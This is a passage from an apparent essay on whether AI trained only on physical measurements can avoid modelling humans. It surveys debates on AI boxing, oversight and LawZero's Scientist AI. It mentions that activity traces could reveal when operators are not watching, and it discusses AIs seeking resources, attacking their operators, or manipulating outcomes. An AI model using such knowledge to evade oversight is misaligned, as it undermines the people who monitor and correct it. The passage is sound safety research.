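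The rule that produces this saving is only about 12 bits long. If a model picks the length of the cycle from 32 possibilities, that takes 5 bits. Placing the two quiet days within the week takes about 3 more, and giving the size of the drop as one of 16 values takes 4. The rule would save 12 bits in 44 daytime hours, although a model would need several weeks of data to confirm it. After that, the model would save another 1,200 bits every year without learning anything new about people.

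Irregular events follow no short rule. A model would have to learn the date of each French curfew, for example, or infer it from another instrument's data.

### What more data would add

A weekly cycle at one seismometer could come from a machine on a timer. Combining instruments rules out many such explanations. Human activities affect ground vibration, magnetic fields and nitrogen dioxide differently, so an AI with all three measurements could probably tell an electric railway from a motorway, and either from a jumping crowd. With records from hundreds of cities, it would also find that the quietest day of the week differs between regions. Populations with different customs explain that more simply than hundreds of separate timers.

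A very capable system might notice how the drop in noise spread between countries in 2020 and guess that something contagious was moving among whatever makes the noise. But a financial crisis or a fuel shortage could spread in a similar way.

Recordings of speech would add far more. Few radio archives keep the raw voltages needed to recover an FM programme, but fibre-optic cables are another possible source. In *Privacy Concerns of DAS*, Smith, Lythgoe and colleagues (2026) report recovering intelligible speech from cables in a working geophysical survey. Neural networks transcribed the speech, and another network made it clearer by removing noise. Coiled cable, such as the spare loops that installers leave in access networks, picked up sound better than straight cable.

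According to Slashdot's *Fiber Optic Cables Can Eavesdrop On Nearby Conversations*, a summary of a report in *Science*, eavesdropping through fibre-optic cable worked only when the cable was coiled and lying on the surface within 5 metres of the speaker, and 20 centimetres of soil made the words less clear. *Hiding an Ear in Plain Sight* also describes ordinary fibre as too insensitive to airborne sound, and its researchers had to add a device that improved the pickup before they could recover conversations.

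Even a little speech can hold more information than a lot of traffic noise. Someone talking at 150 words a minute, with perhaps 5 to 10 bits of information in each word, produces 750 to 1,500 bits a minute, so one or two minutes of clear speech would match what the weekend rule saves in a year. But the transcriptions in Slashdot's account came from Whisper, a program already trained on a huge amount of human speech. A model trained only on physical data would have to work out the language from the sounds, with little to connect a word to the thing it refers to. A few stray conversations would not be enough for that, but thousands of hours of broadcasts might be, at least for learning which words tend to follow which.

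Without speech, even a very large collection of measurements leaves out most of what an AI would need to manipulate someone, such as whom they trust and which arguments would persuade them.

Knowing only when people are active could still help an AI system that wanted to avoid attention. The interference flags at the MeerKAT telescope suggest when people nearby start work, have lunch and go home. A system with similar information about its own operators would have a good idea of when nobody was watching.

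### Different physics or different minds

By davidad's test, training inputs are safe if they would be just as likely in a world with different minds and different physics. Every real measurement fails this test, including those with no human trace. For example, a hydrogen atom emits 21 cm waves when the spins of its electron and proton change their relative direction. Davidad's imaginary universe follows the Bohr model, in which neither particle has a spin, so the early-universe 21 cm signal that astronomers are looking for would not exist there. An AI that found this signal in its data could rule that universe out. Air bubbles in ancient ice and tremors on the Moon also depend on how real atoms behave. Only inputs such as games, mathematics and simulations with random settings come close to passing.

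The test is so strict because *Side-channels* is about keeping an AI from learning virology and biochemistry as well as psychology. A system that knew real chemistry might help someone design a dangerous virus even if it knew nothing about people. davidad also argues that we needn't assume a superintelligent system could deduce any physical fact by logic alone. If he is right, leaving such facts out of the data would actually limit what the system could know.

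In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant's concern leads to a weaker standard, which is that a system's knowledge should have little mutual information with human preferences. A system can meet this standard and still know any amount of physics. They also distinguish what people want from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan because it looks good. Their argument about audits mainly concerns these procedures.

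Most human traces are fairly harmless by this standard. A quiet weekend in the data suggests that people like days off. The timing of Barcelona's traffic lights suggests which road the city considers more important. Neither would help an AI guess whether an engineer will approve its design for a transit network.

The masks that observatories store with their data may be an exception. Astronomers adjusted the flagging programs that produce them until the results looked right, so a model that learned to reproduce the masks would also learn something about what astronomers accept as clean data. If those astronomers later used the model to analyse new observations, their checks on its results would be slightly less independent.

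Measuring how much a model knows about people is hard, partly because people are made of atoms, so any fact about chemistry is in some sense a fact about them. Garrabrant discussed this in 2021 with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind. One listener suggested counting only the information that remains after accounting for physics and other background facts, which is a form of conditional mutual information. Garrabrant thought the right concept might not exist yet.

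He compared the problem to making a credit-scoring system that isn't racist. Developers can test whether another program can work out applicants' race from the system's internal values, and train the system until the other program can't. A similar check on a seismic model might raise false alarms, because loudness alone carries some information about the day of the week.

### The cost to human oversight

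Shah's main objection is that avoiding human models would also mean giving up a lot of human oversight. If people inspect how a system reasons and reward the reasoning they like, the system will learn about those people, and it could easily learn more this way than from any physical trace. One verdict of "good" or "bad" carries up to one bit about what a person approves of, so 100,000 verdicts could carry up to 100,000 bits, all about the judgement that Kumar and Garrabrant want to keep independent. A developer who planned to train a model this way would gain little by first removing signs of weekends from its seismic data.

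Shah first argued that the task matters most, because a physics system needs to know little about people and a marketing system needs to know a lot, whatever kind of feedback they get. Garrabrant persuaded him that it also matters whether people judge only a system's answers or also how it reached them. Shah then guessed that judging the reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but increase it by only about 1% in a marketing system. He admitted that he had made up the factor of ten, but it seems right that the proportional increase would be larger for the physics system, which would have so little human information to start with.

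Garrabrant sees risks both in guiding how an AI system reasons and in leaving it unguided. Without guidance, the system has to discover its own methods, which may be so alien that nobody understands them. With guidance, it will model people, and its overseers then have to tell honest modelling from manipulation. He thinks 20 years of work might produce tools that can tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he has no hope of tools that can reliably spot manipulation in a superintelligent system that models people. A rule against all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule against manipulation alone.

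Human traces make even that rule harder to apply. If an inspector found that a model of ground vibration represented how active people are, the inspector would have to decide whether this was harmless, which is the kind of judgement Garrabrant hoped to avoid.

Shah expects that keeping AI systems ignorant of people will protect us best while those systems are only somewhat smarter than we are. Such a system would find it hard to act against people successfully if it knew little about them. A far more intelligent system with goals of its own might want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, and it could learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on this approach forever.

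A system might also be dangerous without knowing that humans exist. Another participant pointed out that an AI that understood agents in general could attack whoever was running it. Garrabrant considered reasoning about agents less risky than modelling people, but still risky, and he was unsure whether a very powerful system could work without it. If it can't, removing human traces would protect against only part of the danger.

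Garrabrant and Shah both thought an approach based on science alone would probably fail. Garrabrant still wanted researchers to explore it because he was also pessimistic about the alternatives. Shah thought a plan built on human guidance was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

### Does useful work require knowing about people?

Shah also argues that a system without human models will be less useful. A system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the number of candidates. Picking one behaviour out of a million takes about 20 bits, and picking a good one for a complicated job takes many more. A system that has to stay ignorant of what people want can't receive all of those bits, which limits how helpful it can be. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even if a system could prove any theorem or build things atom by atom,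 someone would still need to work out how to turn that ability into a better future.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, asked during the 2021 discussion what a system that couldn't deal with people would be good for. He has also argued that an AI that knew only mathematics might produce many impressive proofs but would not stop another group from building a more dangerous AI soon afterwards. Garrabrant's most concrete suggestion was technology for scanning human brains, which might let people run faithful copies of human advisers instead of AI systems trained to imitate them. Shah thought scientific knowledge alone might be powerful enough to make the difference, but would bet against it.

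*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a post that builds on davidad's argument, claims that developers could seal an AI off from outside information with little or no loss of performance. Readers made a similar objection to this post. One replied that keeping the AI ignorant would itself reduce its performance, for example in designing a faster computer chip. The AI would need to know in detail how today's chip factories work, which tools are available and what counts as a working chip. A fully capable AI could also buy the land for a new factory, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The reader thought that, at best, a few very narrow parts of this work would be the same in a universe with different physics. The post's author accepted that this might be a big problem, but still wanted experiments to find out how much a sealed AI could do.

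Another reader pointed out that the knowledge required depends on the goal. Pure mathematics requires no knowledge of the world, curing cancer requires a lot of chemistry and biology, and winning an election requires knowing how society works. The author replied that cancer research would be much safer than politics, because developers could still keep models of humans out of it.

The usefulness objection is much stronger against davidad's standard than against Kumar and Garrabrant's. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from real proteins and so fails davidad's test completely. But it needs hardly any information about what people want, and Shah himself cited it as evidence that AI can do some science at a superhuman level without such information. Chip design is a harder case because it involves dealing with suppliers and officials. People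 could do that part and leave only the physics to the AI, although this would be slower than letting one system do everything.

### Keeping the human model

A newer proposal allows an AI to know about people but tries to remove any motive to misuse that knowledge. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, describes the 2026 version of Scientist AI, a design from the research organisation LawZero. Its main component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a given statement is true. An honest Predictor would model other agents' plans and deceptions, since many forecasts depend on them, but would have no stake in what happens.

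LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* proposes training data that presents direct measurements and proven results as facts, and everything else as claims, recording who made them, where and when. A seismometer's readings from the night of the World Cup final would be facts, while a supporter's complaint about a disallowed goal would be evidence only that someone had complained. LawZero expects the Predictor to learn about people from the recorded claims without learning to imitate them.

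The training must also never depend on the consequences of the Predictor's answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A Predictor whose training never rewards it for influencing events should have no reason to make its predictions come true in this way. If this failed and the Predictor developed goals anyway, it would already have the knowledge of people that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to withhold. LawZero offers a mathematical bound on the probability of producing a dangerous Predictor, but says the proposal's assumptions would benefit from experimental tests.

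Scientist AI also uses its knowledge of people as a safeguard. Before releasing an answer, it estimates how much doing so would raise the risk of harm compared with not answering. In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system declines to answer. An AI trained only on physical science might make the first estimate but not the second, which depends on what the user is likely to do.
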